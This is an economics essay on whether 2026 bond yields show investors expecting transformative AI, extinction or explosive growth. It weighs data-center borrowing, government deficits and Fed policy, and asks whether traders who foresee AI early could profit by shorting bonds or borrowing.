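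The companies may also be wrong that their data centers will pay off. Yardeni cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that data center operators need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to earn a healthy return, while projected revenue is $3.6 trillion. But the companies' borrowing raises interest rates now, even if the data centers don't pay for themselves.

The Ramsey rule can still hold in this case. A higher rate leads people to save more and postpone some spending, so their consumption starts lower and grows faster. By contrast, people who expect to become rich or die soon save less.

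Robertson reports that companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026) gives a narrower count by economists at AMRO, an office that monitors East and Southeast Asian economies. They found that five companies issued about $160 billion of dollar debt in the first three quarters, equal to a fifth of what the US Treasury raised from bonds of ten years or longer.

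AMRO then compared days when these companies announced new bonds with other days. Across 14 announcements between January 2023 and October 2026, the ten-year Treasury yield rose by an average of 3.8 basis points more than usual. The real yield accounted for about 3.1 basis points of this, and breakeven inflation did not change significantly. When the same rise is divided instead into the term premium and expected short-term rates, the term premium accounts for 2.5 basis points, and expected short-term rates did not change significantly.

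This fits the idea that investors want a higher return for holding so much long-term debt. If none of the effect faded, the 14 announcements would together have added about half a percentage point to yields. But 14 is a small sample, and companies choose when to sell bonds. If they prefer days when the economic outlook is good, some of the rise would have happened anyway.

The effect of this borrowing on government debt depends on whether investors treat corporate and Treasury bonds as substitutes. Yardeni Research, quoted in Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026), saw a "classic crowding-out effect", because Treasury yields had risen while the gap between corporate and Treasury yields had hardly changed. But the gap has widened for the largest AI borrowers. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) argues that their bonds are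 therefore becoming less like Treasury bonds and should compete with them less.

### Government deficits

The economist Robin Brooks blames the US budget deficit, which was on course to reach about 6% of GDP in 2026. Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, relies on an accounting identity:

household saving + company saving + government saving = current account balance

Each term is net of investment, and company saving includes saving by banks. A government deficit counts as negative saving, and a negative total means the country is borrowing from abroad. In the technology boom of the early 2000s, companies outside finance switched from net saving to net borrowing, and for a few years they accounted for the whole US current account deficit. In the first quarter of 2026, these companies were still net savers, and the government was the big borrower.

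That is a useful check on claims about the size of the AI boom, but it doesn't settle the question. A company that spends its cash on data centers instead of lending it out leaves less money for other borrowers, just as a new borrower would, even if it remains a net saver. The data also end in March, before most of the rise in yields. A large deficit better explains why yields are high than why they rose, unless the deficit grew or investors became more worried about it.

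Many experts nevertheless share Brooks's concern. Clark Center Forum's *What is Driving Up Yields?* (October 2026) described a poll of finance experts in which about 80%, weighted by confidence, agreed that worsening government finances had contributed substantially to the rise in yields in advanced economies. Many added that other causes mattered too. One fund manager told Reuters that in Europe, spending on defense, energy security and infrastructure mattered more than AI.

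Brooks found a second piece of evidence in early November, when AI shares fell after the midterm elections because investors feared tighter rules on data centers. He reported in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026) that two-year and ten-year yields fell that week, but the ten-year forward rate starting ten years ahead did not. Brooks argued that this forward rate should have fallen too if AI had been pushing it up, and took the result as a sign of worry about government debt.

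The October scare supports the opposite conclusion. The ten-year yield fell by 9 basis points and the thirty-year yield by 10, so the average rate for years eleven to thirty must have fallen by about 10. The two scares were also about different things. Delays in data center permits would mostly affect borrowing over the next few years and need not change rates for the 2040s.

### Inflation and the Federal Reserve

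Inflation can raise real yields even when long-run expected inflation does not change, because central banks respond to inflation by raising short-term rates. *AI financing needs do not override cyclical drivers of yield*, by the bond manager PIMCO, attributes the rise in long yields after late February far more to changing expectations of Fed policy than to AI borrowing. By December 1, investors fully expected the Fed to raise its rate by a quarter of a percentage point on December 9, according to Dow Jones' *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026).

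Short-term real yields support PIMCO's explanation. On December 3 the two-year TIPS yield was 2.81%, only half a percentage point below the thirty-year yield. Fed policy is the most natural explanation for such a high two-year yield, because explosive growth in the 2040s would not raise it and investors need little extra return for holding such a short bond.

But the Fed may be raising rates partly because of AI. In an ING commentary, *The AI-inflation tug of war that’s driving markets crazy*, Smith (2026) asks whether the Fed is responding to persistent inflation, worsened by the crisis in the Middle East, or to an AI boom that has made existing rates too low. In the week of the CoreWeave scare, high inflation figures pushed two-year swap rates, which largely reflect expected Fed policy, up by 20 basis points, but the rates fell by the same amount within hours.

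Fed officials disagree about AI's effect on interest rates too. In February 2026, governor Michael Barr said the boom was "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates". Vice chair Philip Jefferson similarly argued that a lasting rise in productivity growth would probably raise r*, at least temporarily (The Star, *Fed sees AI lifting neutral interest rate*, 2026). Both the Ramsey rule and the demand for investment support Jefferson's argument. Kevin Warsh, then the nominee for Fed chair, however, expected AI to lower inflation and so allow rate cuts.

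The two sides are partly talking about different things. A common rule of thumb for central banks is

policy rate = r* + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2%)

With r* at 1% and inflation at 3%, the policy rate is 4.5%. If AI raises r* to 1.5% but lowers inflation to 2.5%, the rate falls to 4.25%, as Warsh would expect. But once inflation is back at 2%, the policy rate is 3.5% with the higher r* and 3% without it, as Barr would expect.

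Companies build data centers before anyone becomes more productive by using them, and the construction adds to demand immediately. If r* rises to 1.5% while inflation rises to 3.5%, the rule gives a policy rate of 5.75%. Levin (2026) raised this objection about timing in October in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, describing Warsh's argument as a long-run bet at a time when AI was adding to inflation.

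By November, Warsh was giving more attention to AI's risks, including job losses and a fall in share prices. He also said that growth could be sustained "at a level substantially higher than the long-run average" (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*). Under the Ramsey rule, higher sustained growth would be a reason to expect a higher r*. Warsh did not mention inflation, although many of his colleagues blamed data centers for rising prices.

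Evidence from bond yields up to 2025 slightly favors a lower r*, since Christensen and Rudebusch's estimates fell around AI releases. But PIMCO's *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates* points out that movements on release dates only measure how far a new model exceeded or fell short of expectations. AI could have raised yields gradually between releases.

### Looking for fear of extinction

None of these explanations involves extinction. Smith came closest, joking that investors had taken CoreWeave's troubles as a sign of doom for data centers, the US economy or "all of humanity (delete as appropriate)".

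Some of the rise could still reflect a fear of extinction that nobody mentions. If the thirty-year real rate would have been 2% without AI, the implied chance of extinction or explosive growth within thirty years rose from 20% in March to 32% in December. That assumes AI caused the whole increase in the rate. If expected AI growth caused only 14% of the increase (ING's 70% of a fifth), the implied chance rose to about 22%.

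Other market data can help to separate the explanations. The table shows what each would usually do if nothing else changed.

| Cause of higher real yields | Forward real rates | Breakeven inflation | Private saving | Share prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More fear of extinction | Rise from the date of the danger | No change | Falls | Fall |
| Explosive growth expected | Rise as the boom approaches | Unclear | Falls | Rise or fall, depending on σ |
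| More AI borrowing | Rise, mostly for the next few years | Little change | Rises | Unclear |
| Larger deficits | Rise, including distant ones | Rises if investors fear inflation | Rises | Usually fall |
| Tighter Fed policy | Rise for the next few years | Falls | Rises | Fall |

Forward rates show no sign that investors fear extinction soon. TIPS yields on December 3 imply real rates of roughly 2.8% for the first two years, 3.0% for the next eight and 3.5% for the twenty after that. The extra half point after 2036 could reflect a chance of about 10% that extinction or explosive growth comes in those twenty years. It could just as easily reflect an ordinary term premium or worry about government debt.

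If people feared extinction, households would also be saving less. Brooks's figures suggest that the shortage of saving comes from the government, although they cover only the start of the year.

Share prices don't suggest much fear either. Between the end of March and December 3, the thirty-year real yield rose by 0.56 percentage points. If a higher yearly risk of extinction had caused the whole rise, share prices in Barro's 2005 model would have fallen by about an eighth. Instead, Robertson reported record highs in August. Analysts were raising their earnings forecasts, though, so strong profits could have offset some of the effect of fear on share prices.

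The US ten-year breakeven rate fell from 2.36% to 2.15% in November. Cheaper oil and central banks' readiness to raise rates explain that fall better than fear of extinction, which would have left the rate unchanged. Other market moves that month looked more like fear of extinction, because AI shares fell while real yields probably rose. 金融界's *AI抛售风暴之下，市场交易逻辑从抗通胀转向防经济放缓* (2026) reports that inflation-linked government bonds around the world lost 1.9% over the month, while ordinary ones lost only 0.4%.

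## Whether investors who expect AI soon can profit and correct the price

Bond yields in late 2026 give little sign that investors expect extinction or explosive growth soon, but investors could be wrong. Chow and colleagues argued in January 2023 that either low long-term real rates were right and transformative AI was far off, or rates were too low and anyone who recognized this could get rich by betting that they would rise.

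The second half of the dilemma assumes that investors who are right about AI can profit from it. A third possibility is that the market is wrong, but the investors who know this can't make enough money from the mistake to correct it.

### Shorting bonds and borrowing early

Chow and colleagues proposed two ways to act on a belief in early AI. One is to short long-term government bonds, which means borrowing a bond, selling it, and buying it back later to return it. A trader who shorts the thirty-year bond that yields 2% receives $55.21. If the yield then jumps to 5%, the bond costs $23.14 to buy back, and the trader keeps $32.07. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has written that he held such a position. People without a professional trading account can buy funds that short the bonds for them.

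Chow and colleagues estimated the profit using the rule of thumb that a bond's price falls by its duration (roughly, the average number of years until its payments arrive) times the rise in its yield. By this rule, a fund with a duration of 20 years would lose 60% if yields rose by three percentage points. The rule overstates the loss when yields rise by this much. If the yield on a single payment due in 20 years rose from 1.6% to 4.6%, its price would fall by 44%.

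They applied the same rule to the $17 trillion of US government debt in private hands, which had an average duration of about four years. A three-point rise in rates would cost its owners 12%, or $2 trillion, and about half of that loss would be on bonds with more than ten years to run. Their headline figure was therefore $1 trillion "lying on the table". Traders could never collect all of it, because their own selling would lower prices before they had finished.

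The other proposal is to borrow now and spend the money, perhaps on AI safety research. Under the Ramsey rule with extinction risk added, someone who would normally accept a real rate of 3% but sees a 5% yearly chance of extinction gains by borrowing at any real rate below about 8%. The loan works as a prepaid bet, since the bank pays now and is repaid only if extinction doesn't happen first.

Investors who expect AI soon benefit from borrowing as soon as they get the money, even if nobody else ever comes to agree with them. Shorting bonds is profitable only if yields rise while money is still worth having.

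### A profit nobody can use

A contract that pays $100 on the day after transformative AI arrives would be worthless to its last owner, who would be either dead or so rich that $100 hardly mattered. Investors who understood this would not buy it at any earlier date, except in the hope of reselling it to someone who didn't. Shorting bonds has the same flaw if yields rise only once the AI is here, because the investor's money is tied up until it is worthless.

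An investor who sees this will skip the trade and spend more. But one person's spending can't move the world's interest rates. World output is around $100 trillion a year and people save roughly a quarter of it, so a billionaire who spends an extra $1 billion a year reduces the world's saving by 0.004%. Tens of millions of ordinary savers would have to save less before rates changed noticeably. If yields respond to AI in this way, they reflect the expectations of people with retirement accounts more than the judgment of the best-informed traders.

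But the trade can pay off much earlier, because yields rise as soon as other investors come to expect the change, which could be years before it happens. Chow and colleagues argued that anyone who refuses the bet because of this objection must believe both that AI will take over almost overnight and that market prices won't reflect this until then.

That is a good answer to the objection that the short can never pay off, but it means the trader is now betting on when other people will change their minds. A trader who is right about AI can still misjudge that timing.

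Commenters on Chow and colleagues' post argued over the example of Covid-19. Some had been stocking up on supplies by early February 2020, while US shares began to crash only on February 20. Others replied that the market was still about three weeks ahead of the general public, and that clear evidence of the virus spreading in several countries outside China arrived only around February 20. Some people who had bought options that pay when shares fall made large profits. They were able to benefit because a pandemic takes weeks to build and they survived to spend the money.

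### How long the winner needs

Suppose someone is certain that money will stop mattering in exactly ten years. They have $1 million, no other income and no interest, and σ is 1. Without a bet, they spend $100,000 a year. Or they can put $200,000 into a short position that doubles when yields rise, and live on $80,000 a year until yields rise. If yields never rise, they hold the position until the end and the $200,000 is wasted.

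The table shows how confident they must be that yields will rise in time.

| Years left when yields rise | Chance of the rise that makes the bet worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 1 | Not worthwhile even if certain |
| 2 | 89% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 5 | 64% |

After nine lean years, the winner has $480,000 and one year left to spend it, so most of the money adds little to their satisfaction. A trader who gave up early and recovered part of the stake could accept somewhat lower odds, but the pattern would be the same.

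Small bets need much less time. A stake of $10,000 is worthwhile with only one year left if the chance of the rise is above about 55%, because an extra $20,000 is easy to enjoy in a year. But a few people betting $10,000 each don't move the price of Treasury bonds. Correcting the market would take large bets, which are worth making only if the correction comes years before the AI does.

### Planning for the worlds one survives

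Borrowing avoids this problem, but borrowers must repay their debts if extinction doesn't happen. People who fear extinction should plan for the futures in which they survive, just as a card player who can win only by drawing one particular card plays as if that card is coming, because their choices make no difference otherwise.

Borrowing does not help investors who think the world might end tomorrow, because they would have no time to enjoy the money. With more notice it can help them, because they can enjoy what they spend in the meantime whether or not they survive afterward.

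How much they gain depends on the probability of extinction. Take someone with $2 million to spend over forty years, or $50,000 a year, who learns of a 50% chance of extinction in ten years. At a real interest rate of zero and with σ at 1, their best plan is to spend $80,000 a year for the first ten years and $40,000 a year after that if they survive. Switching to this plan is worth about as much to them as a 6% increase in spending every year. If the chance of extinction is 10%, the best plan is about $54,000 a year followed by $48,600, and switching is worth only a 0.1% increase.

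Many people wouldn't bother to rearrange their finances for a gain of 0.1%, but the Ramsey rule assumes that they do. If everyone raised their spending by 8%, as this person should, interest rates would move. If people don't bother, yields could understate a moderate fear of extinction, even among those who take the danger seriously.

### Too little money behind the belief

In the model by Chow and colleagues, a 50% chance of transformative AI within five years adds 13 percentage points to the thirty-year real rate. If investors with 1% of wealth believe in that chance and the rest ignore AI, the wealth-weighted average rate rises by 0.13 points, too little for anyone to notice.

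One commenter on the post suspected that traders had not assigned any probability to transformative AI, in which case prices could not reflect one. Others found it hard to believe that so few traders had considered such a widely publicized subject, and pointed out that ignoring it would mean missing a chance to profit.

A well-informed minority can sometimes move a price a long way. Chow and colleagues cite the economist Armen Alchian, who in 1954 inferred that hydrogen bombs contained lithium because shares in lithium producers had risen by 461% after the bomb tests were announced. But buyers of those shares could sell them within months, and a lithium producer is tiny compared with the market for US government debt.

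Traders with little money can borrow to make bigger bets, but lenders limit those bets by requiring collateral, and they ask for more when a position loses money. Someone who shorted a thirty-year inflation-linked bond in October 2023, when the real yield averaged 2.48%, would have been down about 20% by September 2024, when it averaged 1.93%. A trader who had put up $20 for every $100 of bonds sold would have lost all of it. Anyone with enough money to keep the position open until December 2026 made about 13%.

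Professional traders have further reasons not to make this bet. A commenter who knew the trading firm Jane Street wrote that it doesn't make multi-year bets on interest rates, and that an employee who wanted to would have to leave and find a backer with hundreds of millions of dollars. Another commenter worried that everyone open to the idea may have already placed the bet. In that case, the next trader may wait years for yields to move and then have only three normal years in which to use the fortune.

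For people who expect AI soon, AI shares are a more tempting investment than shorting bonds. Nvidia's shares have gained far more since January 2023 than a short position in bonds could have earned without heavy borrowing. AI shares also pay off if the technology is merely very profitable. So even these investors mostly buy shares, which doesn't directly affect bond yields.

### A short position opened in January 2023

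The trade that Chow and colleagues recommended has made money. According to FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, a series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database, the thirty-year real yield averaged 1.42% in January 2023. At that yield, a zero-coupon inflation-linked bond paying $100 in thirty years costs

100 / 1.0142^30 = $65.51

with all amounts in January 2023 dollars. On December 3, 2026, the thirty-year real yield was 3.31% and the bond had about 26.1 years left, so its price was roughly

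100 / 1.0331^26.1 = $42.74

A trader who sold at the first price and bought back at the second made $22.77, or 35% of the sale price. This calculation assumes the cash from the sale kept up with inflation and leaves out the fee for borrowing the bond. If the yield had jumped to 3.31% on the first day, the gain would have been 43%. Waiting reduces the gain because a zero-coupon bond's price rises as its payment date approaches.

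The result is sensitive to the closing date. *The Scott Bessent Trade* (Kotok, 2026) put the thirty-year real yield at about 2.95% on September 24, when the same position would have been up 29%.

But the short would have earned the same 35% if US government deficits had pushed yields up and AI had played no part. The profit therefore confirms the prediction that yields would rise, but not the trader's reason for making it.

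The timing of the rise doesn't suggest that AI caused it either. More than half of it came by October 2023, while the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation. From then until May 2026, a period of rapid AI progress, the monthly average in FRED rose only a quarter of a percentage point, to 2.73%.

The 1.7-point rise since then has several competing explanations, including Fed policy, deficits and borrowing for data centers. It should be read with the same caution that Chow and colleagues applied to an earlier rise. The thirty-year real rate went up by two points during 2022, from −0.4% to 1.6%, and they thought inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were much more plausible causes than AI.

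### Investors and AI researchers

Some prominent researchers expect far more from AI soon than bond investors seem to. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, provisionally put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). The same month, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *"Sock puppets"* (2026).

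If investors adopted Legg's number and also thought that such an AI would bring growth of 30% a year from 2028, the ten-year real yield would rise by about 8.6 percentage points with σ at 1. If they instead thought it would kill everyone, the yield would rise by 10.5 points. The actual ten-year real yield on December 2 was 2.91%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). For that yield to include either rise, it would have to be about −6% or −8% without AI, so investors clearly don't believe anything of the kind.

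They could still agree with Legg about the technology. An AI that can do the ordinary range of human thinking might take many years to transform the economy, or might never raise growth to 30%. Bond yields are compatible with a future Halperin described in the Macro Musings interview, in which growth surges as it did in the late 1990s and AI companies' revenue rises very fast, but economic growth comes nowhere close to 30%.

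Christiano's warning is harder to reconcile with them. He gave no number, and a takeover need not mean extinction. But if it does, and "high" means a 20% chance spread evenly over three years, the danger adds 2.2 percentage points to a ten-year real yield. Without it, the yield would be about 0.7%, which is not absurd, since it was below −1% in early 2022.

Shorter bonds are a much better test of a danger so close. The same 20% risk adds 7.4 points to a two-year real yield, because the risk is concentrated in the few years before the bond pays. The two-year TIPS yield was 2.81% on December 3. If that included the 7.4 points, the yield without the danger would be about −4.6%, at a time when the Fed was expected to raise rates. Investors as a group therefore don't assign even a 20% chance to the danger Christiano fears.

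Halperin noted that people in San Francisco are moving tens of billions of dollars, and their own careers, because they believe another industrial revolution is close. So both they and the bond investors who disagree have put money behind their views. AI researchers know more about the technology, but bond investors have a better record of judging how quickly an economy can change.

### How far to move toward the market

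A forecaster who finds that the market disagrees can treat moderate yields as evidence and apply Bayes' rule. Let p be the forecaster's original probability that transformative AI will arrive within ten years. Let a be the chance that yields would stay moderate even if it were coming, and b the chance that they would stay moderate if it weren't. The revised probability is

p × a / [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

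Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has a 50% chance of arriving soon, and that there is a 95% chance of seeing low interest rates if it doesn't. If markets are very good at foreseeing AI, the chance of seeing low rates when AI is coming soon might be 10%, and the forecaster should lower their estimate from 50% to about 10%. If markets can barely foresee it, that chance might be 90%, and the forecaster should lower their estimate only to 49%.

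The obstacles to profiting from a correct belief all increase *a*. Big bets pay off only if other investors come to agree years in advance, few wealthy people hold the belief, and those who do prefer to buy AI shares. A value of around 70% for *a* seems reasonable, and would lower the forecaster's probability from 50% to 42%. Chow and colleagues would choose a lower value, because they trust well-informed traders to find and exploit mistakes of this size.

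The forecaster should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Someone who arrived at 50% after considering that most financiers don't expect transformative AI has already used much of the information in the yield.

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI would do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They multiplied ten probabilities, such as 60% for inventing the algorithms and 16% for running them cheaply enough. They used market evidence only as support, in a final appendix. The thirty-year real interest rate was 1.6% in the spring of 2023, which they took as evidence against early AI, but only weak evidence because markets had been so bad at predicting the effects of computers, the internet and cell phones.

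Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave more weight to investors close to the technology. Anthropic had recently raised money at a valuation of about $4 billion. They reasoned that if transformative AI would be worth $100 trillion a year, and Anthropic had a 10% chance of capturing 10% of that for ten years, the company should be worth $10 trillion. They concluded that its investors couldn't believe in such a future.

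This calculation leaves out M, the weight that investors put on money in each future. If σ is 1 and the world became ten times richer, a dollar in that future would be worth a tenth as much to investors, and the $10 trillion would shrink to $1 trillion. That is still about 250 times the actual value, so the inference about what investors believed in 2023 was probably sound.

A forecaster who had deferred to Anthropic's early investors would have badly underestimated the AI industry. Halperin reports that Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold in 2025 alone. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also expected growth in AI spending to slow, but five large technology companies are forecast to invest almost five times as much in 2026 as they did in 2022.

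Deferring to the bond market has worked better so far. Nearly four years after Chow and colleagues wrote that investors did not expect transformative AI within a decade, neither explosive growth nor extinction has occurred. But six years of that decade remain, and someone who gave transformative AI a 50% chance over the ten years, with the same odds each year, would have put the chance of seeing neither by now at 76%.
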